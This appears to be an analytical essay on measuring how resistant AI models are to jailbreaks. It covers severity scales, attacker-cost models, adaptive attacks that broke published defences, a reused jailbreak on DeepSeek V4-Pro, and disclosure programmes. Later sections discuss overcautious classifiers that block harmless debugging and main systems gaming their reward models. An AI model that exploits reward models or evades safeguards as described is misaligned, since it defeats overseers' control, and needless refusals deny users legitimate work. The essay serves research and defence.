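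The repair also widened the margin. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, although it lists debugging as a benign use. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reports this. The announcement gives a figure of 99% for the blocked technique but none for the extra harmless requests, so a reader can't tell how much ordinary work users lost in exchange.

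Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could remove this behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. After the relaunch, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" and argued that software flaws do not disappear because a model refuses to look for them. If a blocked request would have led a defender to repair a flaw, the flaw remains and an attacker could find it with another tool. A wider margin can therefore increase risk as well as reduce it. The hypothetical classifier's table omits this added risk because a blocked harmless request is counted there only as an inconvenience.

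### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no common way to say how bad the Amazon jailbreak was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its levels are none (CJS-0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. The score depends on four axes:

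| Axis | Question | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Help that significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | For how many different targets or tasks does it work? | One technique that works across many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | Success on the first or second try with little skill |
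| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | A method that is public or very easy to find |

Discoverability and ease of weaponization roughly match how Yee divides an attacker's effort, into finding a weakness and then using it. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability, but its score rises if somebody publishes it.

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. People can raise this level if they think the calculation underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, because the developer has no quick way to fix it, or because attackers could combine it with another open jailbreak. The rule stops a developer from reducing an inconvenient result after the axes have been scored, though the developer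 can still score them leniently.

If capability gain is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software for recording what programs do. If a jailbreak had got a model to find the flaw back then, before any other tool could, it would have scored well above zero. If a jailbreak gets a model to find it today, the capability gain is zero, because every security scanner now detects it.

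The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has rated software flaws on a similar scale for years. It runs from 0 to 10 and uses the same five labels, from none to critical. Its base score depends on how easily an attacker can reach and use a flaw and how much damage that does to the affected system. This score does not fall as tools improve. Log4Shell has kept its base score of 10 since 2021 because an unpatched server is still as exposed as it was then. CVSS also allows adjustments over time, but working attack tools keep a CVSS score high, whereas a CJS score falls when other tools have the same ability.

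CVSS and CJS differ because CVSS rates a weakness in the system that will suffer the damage. The victims of a jailbreak are usually somewhere else, so CJS rates what the attacker gains from it. This makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw one model, since withdrawing it achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But it also lowers the severity rating of a developer's jailbreaks when a competitor releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards. If several companies release such models, each can truthfully say that its own jailbreaks add nothing, even though attackers are better equipped than before.

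The jailbreak would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, since weaker models could give every answer, but on the administration's account it would score high for both capability gain and breadth. Using the scale would have focused both sides on whether other models could do the same tasks, which testers can check, though it would not have settled which account was right. The scale also leaves the most important judgement to whoever chooses those tasks, and the companies drafting it sell AI models.

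### The pause in November

Anthropic has since adjusted its margins in the other direction too. Its page for *Claude Fable 5.2* lists two successors to Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards so that they block substantially fewer harmless requests. On June 30, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and FAR.AI's prepared attacks in July didn't produce one either. Anthropic had already warned that somebody would probably find one eventually.

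In November, Anthropic decided that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for its next models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that the company has voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it can improve the classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

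The release pause is separate from a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the pretraining delay is mainly to give the company time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, and that no security incident prompted it.

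A classifier that is adequate for one model can be inadequate for a stronger one even if attackers get no better. Suppose each harmful request the hypothetical classifier misses does ten times as much damage with the new model. To keep the expected damage the same, the developer has to cut the share of harmful requests missed from 2.3% to 0.23%. The developer could do this the same day by lowering the cut-off from 2 to about 1.2, but the share of harmless requests blocked would then rise from 2.3% to 12%. To keep that share at 2.3%, the developer would have to build a classifier that separates the two kinds of request more clearly, with mean scores 4.8 apart instead of 4, which takes time.

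## What does a rating say about real risk, and for how long?

How much harm attackers do with a model depends partly on how hard the model is to break. It also depends on how many people want to break it, how much they can spend, what they gain if they succeed, and whether another model would serve them just as well. These other factors can change while the model stays the same.

### How many attackers can pay

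Suppose 10,000 would-be attackers have $100 each, 100 have $10,000 each, and one has $1 million. If a break costs $58, as FAR.AI calculated for Grok 4.5, all 10,101 can afford it. If it costs $14,200, FAR.AI's lower bound for the models it could not break, only one can. If someone then finds a method ten times cheaper, the price falls to $1,420 and 101 attackers can afford it.

A price increase shuts out only the attackers whose budgets fall between the old price and the new one. Raising the price from $58 to $101 shuts out 10,000 attackers, but raising it from $14,200 to $142,000 shuts out none.

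Attackers with more money may also be better able to use what a break gives them. Suppose a break gives each of the 10,000 poorest attackers a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster they could not otherwise have caused, each of the 100 in the middle group a 1 in 1,000 chance, and the single richest attacker a 1 in 10 chance. Each group then adds 0.1 expected disasters.

| Cost of a break | Attackers who can pay | Expected extra disasters |
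|---|---|---|
| $58 | 10,101 | 0.3 |
| $1,420 | 101 | 0.2 |
| $14,200 | 1 | 0.1 |

The highest price excludes all but one of the attackers, yet a third of the expected harm remains.

Nobody has such a table for real attackers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares how AI companies define dangerous levels of biological ability, and shows that the companies describe attackers mostly in words. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with undergraduate science degrees, and its higher one concerns "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors". It is hard to tell from these phrases whether $14,200 is a lot for these attackers.

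Attackers can also share the work of finding a jailbreak. The terrorist group Boko Haram is reportedly training its members in jailbreaking (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). If one member finds a method and teaches it to the rest, the budget each of them has for finding one hardly matters.

### Does a broken model still work well?

A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, for instance because the model has to decode a disguised request before it can answer it. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. If it were large, an attacker might gain little even from an easy jailbreak.

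Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how much accuracy five Claude models lost under 28 jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. The models answered multiple-choice questions, mainly on biology, with and without each jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible.

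An attacker can choose the strongest jailbreak rather than an average one. The strongest reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. In a small test of 25 harmful biology requests, it got between 92% and 100% past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the model. Making the attack better at evading the classifiers did not make the answers worse.

The tax was higher on questions that need more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost about 40% of its performance under some of the jailbreaks, so multiple-choice questions may understate the loss on real projects. All four researchers work at Anthropic and tested only its models, but they have no obvious interest in finding that jailbreaks work well. They recommend that developers not count on the tax for protection.

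### From red-team hours to expected harm

Engineers in some industries have to write a safety case before they can operate a dangerous system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, follows a British defence standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For misuse of AI, a developer can argue either that the model isn't capable enough to help with serious harm or that safeguards keep attackers from using its abilities.

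In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through an argument about an imaginary developer's safeguards. The attackers each have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Such a person could afford FAR.AI's $14,200 attack, so the protection has to come from the time an attack takes as well as its price.

The developer first asks specialists for a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know. Red-teamers then try to get the model to fulfil these requests, in any order and any wording. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards.

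When red-teamers would have lost an account, the developer tells them and adds time to their score, because actually closing the account would interrupt this test. Another team works out how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks. The developer then combines the curves into an estimate of *E*(*r*), the time an attacker needs to evade the safeguards for *r* requests.

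The next step turns time into risk. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. The expected damage per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Specialists estimate *p*(*t*) for a world without the assistant and for one where it has no safeguards. For the protected assistant, the developer assumes that attackers make the same progress as with the unprotected one, but later. If they make *Q* requests per day of work, then

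$$p_{\text{protected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

The risk that the assistant adds is *R* with the protected assistant minus *R* without any assistant.

Suppose 100 people a year each spend 40 days trying to cause a disaster. Each day of work adds 0.001 percentage points to their chance of success without the assistant, and 0.005 points with its help if they make one request a day. The table shows how the expected number of disasters depends on the safeguards.

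| Situation | Useful days out of 40 | Disasters per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 | 0.04 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 40 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| One day of evasion per request | 20 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Four days of evasion per request | 8 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Ten days to find a universal jailbreak | 30 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Universal jailbreak already public | 40 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

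A system that takes ten days to break with a universal jailbreak gives less protection than one that takes a day to break for each request, because the attacker has to do the work only once. A rating in hours therefore needs to state whether that time gets the attacker one answer or all of them.

The imaginary developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is about to exceed a set limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers still needed time to finish their projects, so a month was fast enough. But a month would be too slow for harms that attackers can cause in only a few days, which they leave as an open problem.

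They call the model a toy with highly uncertain inputs and say some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious numbers. The model assumes, for instance, that the number of attempts per year is fixed, but news of an easy jailbreak might well attract people who would otherwise not have tried.

Clymer and colleagues show how one developer might make its case, but not how to compare it with another's. In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which makes seven recommendations. It asks developers to:

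- test safeguards on shared benchmarks, and report results by type of biological risk along with how many harmless requests they block;
- report in a standard way how easily attackers can get past the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards;
- assess each major way of offering a model separately, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms;
- specify how the safeguards must improve as the model becomes more helpful in biology;
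- report how they reassess the safeguards when new findings emerge;
- give vetted researchers special access as models become more useful to science;
- add other oversight wherever they relax restrictions for these researchers.

GovAI acknowledges that current tests mostly leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine all the layers and indicate which attackers a system can withstand. These levels would resemble a TL-30 label more than a success rate does, because they would specify the type of attacker.

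### Can anyone put a probability on an opponent?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials borrowed a method that engineers had developed for nuclear accidents. They calculated the risk of a terrorist attack by multiplying threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage if it does). Clymer and colleagues use a formula with much the same parts.

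Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that attackers adapt, so their actions depend on how vulnerable a target is. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, added that publishing an estimate can make it wrong. If experts publish a ranking of five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they seem too hard, he will choose the middle one.

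Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can choose attack A, with a 30% chance of success, or attack B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. Since B looks better to the attacker, the standard analysis predicts B and recommends defending only against it.

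But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. If it would, which has a 60% chance, he carries it out. Otherwise he tries A. Defending only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Defending against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000 when B works and 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 96,000 when the attacker turns to A, or 576,000 in total. The table also includes the case where he can check both attacks and chooses A if both would work.

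| What the attacker can find out | Lives saved by defending against B | Lives saved by defending against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B would work | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether each would work | 378,000 | 576,000 |

The right defence depends on what the attacker can learn, even if the defender's probabilities are correct. Attackers of AI models can learn a great deal, because they can test a method on the model itself before using it for anything serious.

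Brown and Cox's other example concerns records of past attacks. It shows how often each kind of attack succeeded, for elite and ordinary attackers.

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is about twice as likely as A to succeed for both groups. A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite attackers have mostly chosen it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defence against A, and if the attackers then switch to B, they will succeed about twice as often as before. Red-teaming results can mislead in the same way. If the best red-teamers mostly attack a model's chemistry safeguards and beginners mostly attack its hacking safeguards, the chemistry safeguards will look weaker than they are.

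A defender of the method replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't allow for knowledge they don't have. The two recommend choosing the defence with the smallest loss in the worst plausible case, and building systems that recover quickly from any attack.

### Modelling the attacker's choice

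Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua and colleagues introduced in 2009, keeps probabilities but derives them from the attacker's decision. *Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) describes it as a response to shortcomings in ordinary risk analysis, which can't represent an opponent's strategy, and in game theory, which usually assumes that each side knows the other's goals and beliefs.

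Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe how it works when the attacker sees the defence before choosing. The defender is unsure what the attacker wants and believes, and expresses this as probability distributions. A computer draws one possible attacker from these distributions, works out which attack would suit that attacker best, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which attack *a* comes out best against defence *d* is the defender's estimate of its probability:

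$$p(a \mid d) = P\bigl(a \text{ maximises the attacker's expected gain, given } d\bigr)$$

The defender repeats the calculation for each possible defence and chooses the one with the best expected result. The probabilities of the attacks change when the defence changes.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* predicts that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others until he gives up, gets caught or finds one he can break. The safety of all AI users then depends heavily on the weakest of the capable models. *Targeting by Transnational Terrorist Groups* (2010) models a similar choice between countries. Each group looks for the country where an attack would cost it least, so stronger defences in one country change how often others are targeted. Groups may misjudge these costs, so some attacks still hit well-defended countries.

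Suppose an attacker can break a strong model for $14,200, break a weaker one for $58, or do neither. The weaker model's help is worth 30% as much to him as the strong model's. The defender thinks there is a 50% chance that the strong model's help is worth $100 to the attacker, a 40% chance that it is worth $10,000 and a 10% chance that it is worth $100,000. If it is worth $10,000, he would lose $4,200 by breaking the strong model but gain $3,000 − $58 = $2,942 by breaking the weaker one, so he breaks the weaker one.

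| Prices | No attack | Weaker model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong $14,200, weaker $58 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Strong $142,000, weaker $58 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Strong $14,200, weaker $14,200 | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Raising the strong model's price tenfold deters nobody, although it leaves the most motivated attacker with worse help. Raising the weaker model's price to the strong model's original price cuts the chance of an attack from 50% to 10%.

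An attacker's choice of model depends on how much better the strong model is. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 still outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on every benchmark. An attacker who needs the best help may therefore put in the work to jailbreak a strong model even when a weaker one is freely available.

Adversarial risk analysis answers part of Brown and Cox's objection, since it allows for an attacker who learns before choosing. But the defender still has to imagine what the attacker might learn and which attacks he might consider. If nobody had thought of the ring attack on KataGo, simulating more attackers would not have revealed it. Banks and colleagues say that the attacker's probabilities are the hardest part to obtain. The method is more useful for comparing defences, as in the table, than for showing that the risk is below a small number.

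### How a rating ages

The price of a break can fall without any change to the model. Suppose better tools halve it every three months, starting from $14,200. The price would drop below $10,000 after about six weeks, and 101 of the 10,101 attackers in the example could then pay it. After about 21 months it would drop below $100, and all 10,101 could pay. If somebody publishes a working method, the price can fall that far in a day.

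In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) show that a rating can depend heavily on which attacks the testers used. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mainly used fixed lists of known attacks or general methods not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead chose an attack to suit each defence, using automated search or people, and adjusted it according to the results. Their attacks broke all 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

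Two of the defences are meant to keep a model following its user's request. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. An online competition with more than 500 entrants also produced 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence worked at all, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their experiment therefore doesn't show what resources an attacker would need to break each one. They also tested each defence alone, while commercial systems combine several. Some of the 12 might still make attacks harder as one layer among others. But the near-zero rates were wrong as ratings against adaptive attackers from the day they were published.

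An attack made for one model can also work on a later one. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) examined V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in May 2026. The model refused every time they asked in plain words for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. They then tried a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, V3.2, and it worked on every request without any changes. This took about 15 minutes of effort, and because the jailbreak already existed, V4-Pro was this easy to break as soon as it came out. They also developed two attacks of their own, in 45 and 150 minutes, that each succeeded 99.6% of the time.

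AI agents can now find new attacks themselves, so the skill and labour needed for a break may keep falling as models improve.

### Patches, bans and reports

Developers can make attacks take longer again by retraining their safeguards on newly discovered jailbreaks, as the imaginary company in Clymer and colleagues' safety case does every 24 hours. An attacker who finds a jailbreak can then use it for only a few requests before he has to search for another. In the earlier example, the attacker needed ten days to get all his answers, and retraining would move that towards ten days for every few answers. No developer has shown that it can do this reliably, and the repairs to KataGo suggest that stopping known attacks may leave similar ones open.

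Account bans work best against people who are still searching for a jailbreak, because their failed attempts look suspicious. Someone who copies a working jailbreak may succeed at once and give the developer little to notice.

A developer can repair only the jailbreaks it knows about, and outsiders often have trouble reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that only OpenAI and Anthropic had real routes for reporting jailbreaks as of August 2026. Those two companies' programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear risks required researchers to sign agreements that could keep them silent indefinitely, even after a repair. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed Grok's developer about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and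 received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he has both experience of the problem and a stake in it.

Nondisclosure agreements keep dangerous methods from spreading, but they also hide the fact that a rating is out of date. If a researcher finds a universal jailbreak and can't disclose it, customers and governments may go on relying on an old result of "none found". The agreements may also stop the researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness, which leaves that model open to attack.

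Anthropic's newer programme for hacking jailbreaks, which it set up after the government restricted Fable 5, is more open. Anybody can report a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar programmes for other dangers and an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, warn every affected company at once, and later publish how long repairs took. Computer security has had a coordinating centre like this since 1988. Repair times would be especially useful for judging a rating, much as police response times are for judging a safe's rating.

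A developer can also reduce risk by paying for jailbreaks. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if their price falls to what a novice might spend. Paying for a jailbreak keeps it from attackers only if the developer also fixes the weakness, because the seller can keep a copy and sell it again.

### Weights that nobody can recall

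None of these measures works on a model that people have already downloaded, such as V4-Pro, whose weights DeepSeek published. The company can release a safer version, but the old copies will still work, and so will every jailbreak found for them. Struppek and colleagues point out that a single published method can enable misuse indefinitely.

A model with published weights can only get easier to break. Before publishing, a developer has to ask whether the safeguards will withstand future attackers, who will have better tools, more computing power and unlimited attempts. A test against current attacks is poor evidence about that. For a model on the developer's own servers, a rating needs to last only until the next repair.

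Published weights also limit how much other developers can reduce risk. If a downloadable model gives a certain kind of help and has a known jailbreak, an attacker can get that help for little more than the cost of running the model, however highly other models are rated. Stronger safeguards on those other models then matter only for help that the downloadable one can't give.

In Clymer and colleagues' formula, the time needed to evade the safeguards is then close to zero, and nobody can raise it. Society can still make attacks less likely to succeed or less damaging when they do, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them. Those measures protect against every model, including those with no safeguards.

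## Is an AI that breaks under a chosen load less aligned?

A successful jailbreak shows that a model can give harmful help, but not necessarily that it has bad aims. AI researchers usually call a model aligned if it acts in line with human intentions and values. Anyone designing a pressure rating has to decide whether a jailbreak counts against alignment. If it does, nobody can rate a model's alignment without attacking it. If it doesn't, resistance to misuse needs its own rating. A third view is that the answer depends on what the model is for.

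### Alignment on every input

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, ask how far a model stays aligned when a user constructs the worst possible input. Let *h*(*x*) be the probability that the model does harm when it receives the input *x*. Ordinary tests estimate the average of *h* over typical inputs. Adversarial alignment requires something stricter:

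$$\max_{x \in A} h(x) \le \varepsilon$$

Here *A* is the set of inputs an attacker can construct, and ε is the highest acceptable probability of harm.

Average-case and worst-case standards can rank models differently. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of helping with any harmful request, while model B has a 0.01% chance but always helps if the request contains one secret phrase. Without the phrase, B is a hundred times less likely to help. But an attacker who knows the phrase will succeed with B every time, compared with 1% of the time with A. If the attacker can keep asking, A will probably fail eventually too.

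In an experiment that is now dated but still instructive, Carlini and colleagues tried to make small language models produce toxic phrases by adding up to 30 tokens to a conversation. The better of two automated attacks worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no safety training, but no more than 8% of the time on Vicuna, which had some. To check whether Vicuna was as robust as it looked, they tested the same attacks on puzzles that were known to have solutions, because a brute-force search had already found inputs that made GPT-2 produce a particular rare word. The better attack solved only 11% of the puzzles, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its low success rate against Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was robust.

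Testers who report "none found" for a current model could run the same check by planting weaknesses in a copy of the model and counting how many their method finds. If it found only one in ten, readers would know that "none found" was weak evidence that the original had no weaknesses.

Carlini and colleagues had more success attacking models that also accept pictures. An attacker can adjust a picture's colours in tiny steps, which isn't possible with words, and their altered pictures succeeded every time against all four models they tried. They conjectured that better text attacks would also break models that only read text. Ehghaghi and colleagues have since confirmed this with gradient attacks on the Qwen2.5 models.

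The case for judging alignment by the worst input doesn't depend on an attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that engineers may want to know how a self-driving car handles the worst possible situation even if they don't expect anybody to stage it. And if a model were powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, even a single failure could be unacceptable.

This standard is too strict because everything fails it. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reported that, to the organisation's knowledge, no machine-learning system with a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. People fail too, as when members of cults give up their possessions, liberty and even lives. Enough pain or exhaustion could probably make almost anyone act badly, but we don't usually conclude that nobody has good values.

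With people, we also look at whether they avoid situations where they are likely to behave badly. A recovering gambler who stays out of casinos has a weakness but not bad aims. Testers could look for similar behavior in an AI agent, for example whether it reports a suspicious email to its user or keeps reading and follows the instructions in it. That would distinguish between two models that both break under the strongest attack.

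### The swindled clerk

One view is that resistance to misuse is a separate property from alignment, and that a jailbroken model is like a bank clerk who pays out money on a well-forged letter. The clerk isn't a thief, even though the bank has a security problem.

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should treat "capability control", meaning hard limits on what a system can do, as a goal separate from alignment. What an aligned model should do depends on the context, since an explanation that suits a biology class may be dangerous elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as an educational one. A hard limit would apply in every context. For example, they argue that a system should never give anyone detailed practical guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal.

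Developers can impose such limits in three places, and Siddiqui and colleagues find weaknesses in each:

| Where the limit is | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave out material that teaches the dangerous skill | Some material slips through, or the model works out the rest from harmless facts |
| The model | Train it to refuse, or try to make it forget | The skill is often only hidden, and more training can bring it back |
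| The surrounding system | Filter requests and answers, restrict tools | Filters make mistakes, and anyone who has the weights can remove them |

They therefore want developers to use all three. They also acknowledge that no current test can certify that a capability is gone rather than just failing to appear.

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that even a perfectly aligned model would need separate limits, because it would still have to judge the context of a request, and an attacker can fake that context. They are replying to the objection that such a model would refuse to help anyone do harm. Better alignment wouldn't help the model detect a faked context, just as more honesty wouldn't help a clerk spot a forgery.

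They also conjecture that capability control causes most of the performance loss from alignment training, because refusing harmless requests is a side effect of the limits rather than of following users' intentions. This remains a conjecture because developers usually train for both at once. But it fits the classifier layer around Fable 5, which blocked a lot of harmless work and gave little evidence about the aims of the model behind it.

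Lin and colleagues similarly distinguish safety from security by intent. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data is a safety failure, while one that somebody jailbreaks to get malicious code is a security failure. They compare safety to a building's structure and security to its locks, neither of which can make up for a lack of the other. But they also describe how one kind of failure leads to the other. A hacker who takes control of a car can make it crash, and a model that is too trusting because its developers gave it faulty objectives is easier to manipulate. A jailbreak of that model succeeds partly because of an alignment problem.

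The comparison with the clerk also fits an attacker who lies about who he is or what he wants much better than one who simply persists. Hughes and colleagues needed thousands of attempts to get the model to comply with some requests, and the later attempts gave it no better reason to help than the earlier ones. Gradient attacks don't tell the model a false story either, because the text they add means nothing to a human reader. A clerk who refuses 999 times and pays out on the thousandth, although nothing has changed, may not be a thief, but no forger has deceived him and his good behaviour is unreliable.

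An attack success rate counts both cases as the same kind of success. A tester could try to separate them by repeating a successful attack with the truth added, such as a plain statement that the user intends to hurt people. If the model now refuses, the false story probably mattered. If it still helps, better information about the user wouldn't have prevented the failure, and it is harder to say the model's alignment is fine.

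### The main system and its helpers

In its essay, FAR.AI considers what the model is used for. Many plans for aligning a powerful AI system rely on other AI systems to train or check it. FAR.AI calls the powerful system the main system and the others helpers. A common helper is the reward model, which learns from people's judgements how to score answers. The main system can then train on far more answers than people could read.

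According to FAR.AI, an aligned main system that attackers can exploit need not be dangerous, especially if it becomes capable enough to repair itself. An exploitable helper is worse, because its errors can shape the main system's aims. The main system may also be under pressure to exploit it. If training rewards high scores, then it rewards any answer that gets a high score by mistake. The essay gives subjective ratings for several methods, including these:

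| Method | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward model's scores | Medium | High | High |
| Training with AI systems that help people judge difficult answers | Medium | High | High |
| Training to imitate examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Auditing a system with separate tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Auditing is less risky because the main system doesn't train on the result. But a developer who has spent heavily on a system will probably respond to a failed audit by adjusting the training and trying again. Suppose an audit wrongly passes a dangerous system 5% of the time. If the developer audits ten equally dangerous versions, and the audit's errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even though nobody has attacked the audit.

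The essay's case for worrying less about main systems has limits, some of which it acknowledges. A capable system with good intentions would attract attackers such as governments, who might trick it into acting against people's interests. A chatbot is also a main system, and a jailbroken one can help someone build a weapon without any helper. The distinction between main systems and helpers is useful for judging how a weakness could spread from one AI system to another, but misuse of the main system can still cause harm.

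How long such weaknesses will last also matters. In a March 2023 essay, FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would, and made clear that these were guesses. It counted the problem as solved if attackers can't in practice cause a catastrophe, even if they can still trick a system into a somewhat bad trade.

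### Can there be a chosen load without an attacker?

A training process selects a reward model's inputs for their high scores, although no person is trying to fool the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, thinks this kind of selection is what makes security hard.

MIRI's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* describes a hypothetical program that receives one kilobyte at a time. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, of which 10¹⁰⁰ make the program misbehave. Given a billion random inputs a second, the program would run until the end of the universe without receiving one of these, but somebody who understands the program might find one. One character says, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Any strong search for a particular result can take a system into states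 that its designers never imagined.

Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* (2017) gives an example without an attacker. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had suggested that an AI rewarded for finding better ways to compress what it observes would be motivated to do science and create art. Yudkowsky objects that the AI could get a far higher reward by having a machine encrypt an endless string of zeros and then reveal the key. The encrypted string looks random, so it can't be compressed, but with the key it shrinks to almost nothing. The AI would have no wish to harm or deceive anybody, and would only have searched harder than Schmidhuber for ways to earn the reward.

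He compares the two kinds of engineering in the language of logic:

$$\text{Bridge: } \exists d\ (d \text{ stands}) \qquad \text{Security: } \exists d\ \forall a\ (d \text{ withstands } a)$$

A bridge builder needs a design that withstands many loads, and a security engineer needs one that withstands every attack an opponent can think of. The bridge builder can rank most loads by weight and check the design against the heaviest, but nobody can rank attacks on a language model this way.

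Search alone can produce a chosen load. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets a higher score from the reward model than any good answer. If the main system writes one answer, there is a 0.1% chance that it is one of these. If it writes 100 and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance rises to 9.5%, and with 5,000 it rises to 99.3%, even though the reward model's error rate stays the same.

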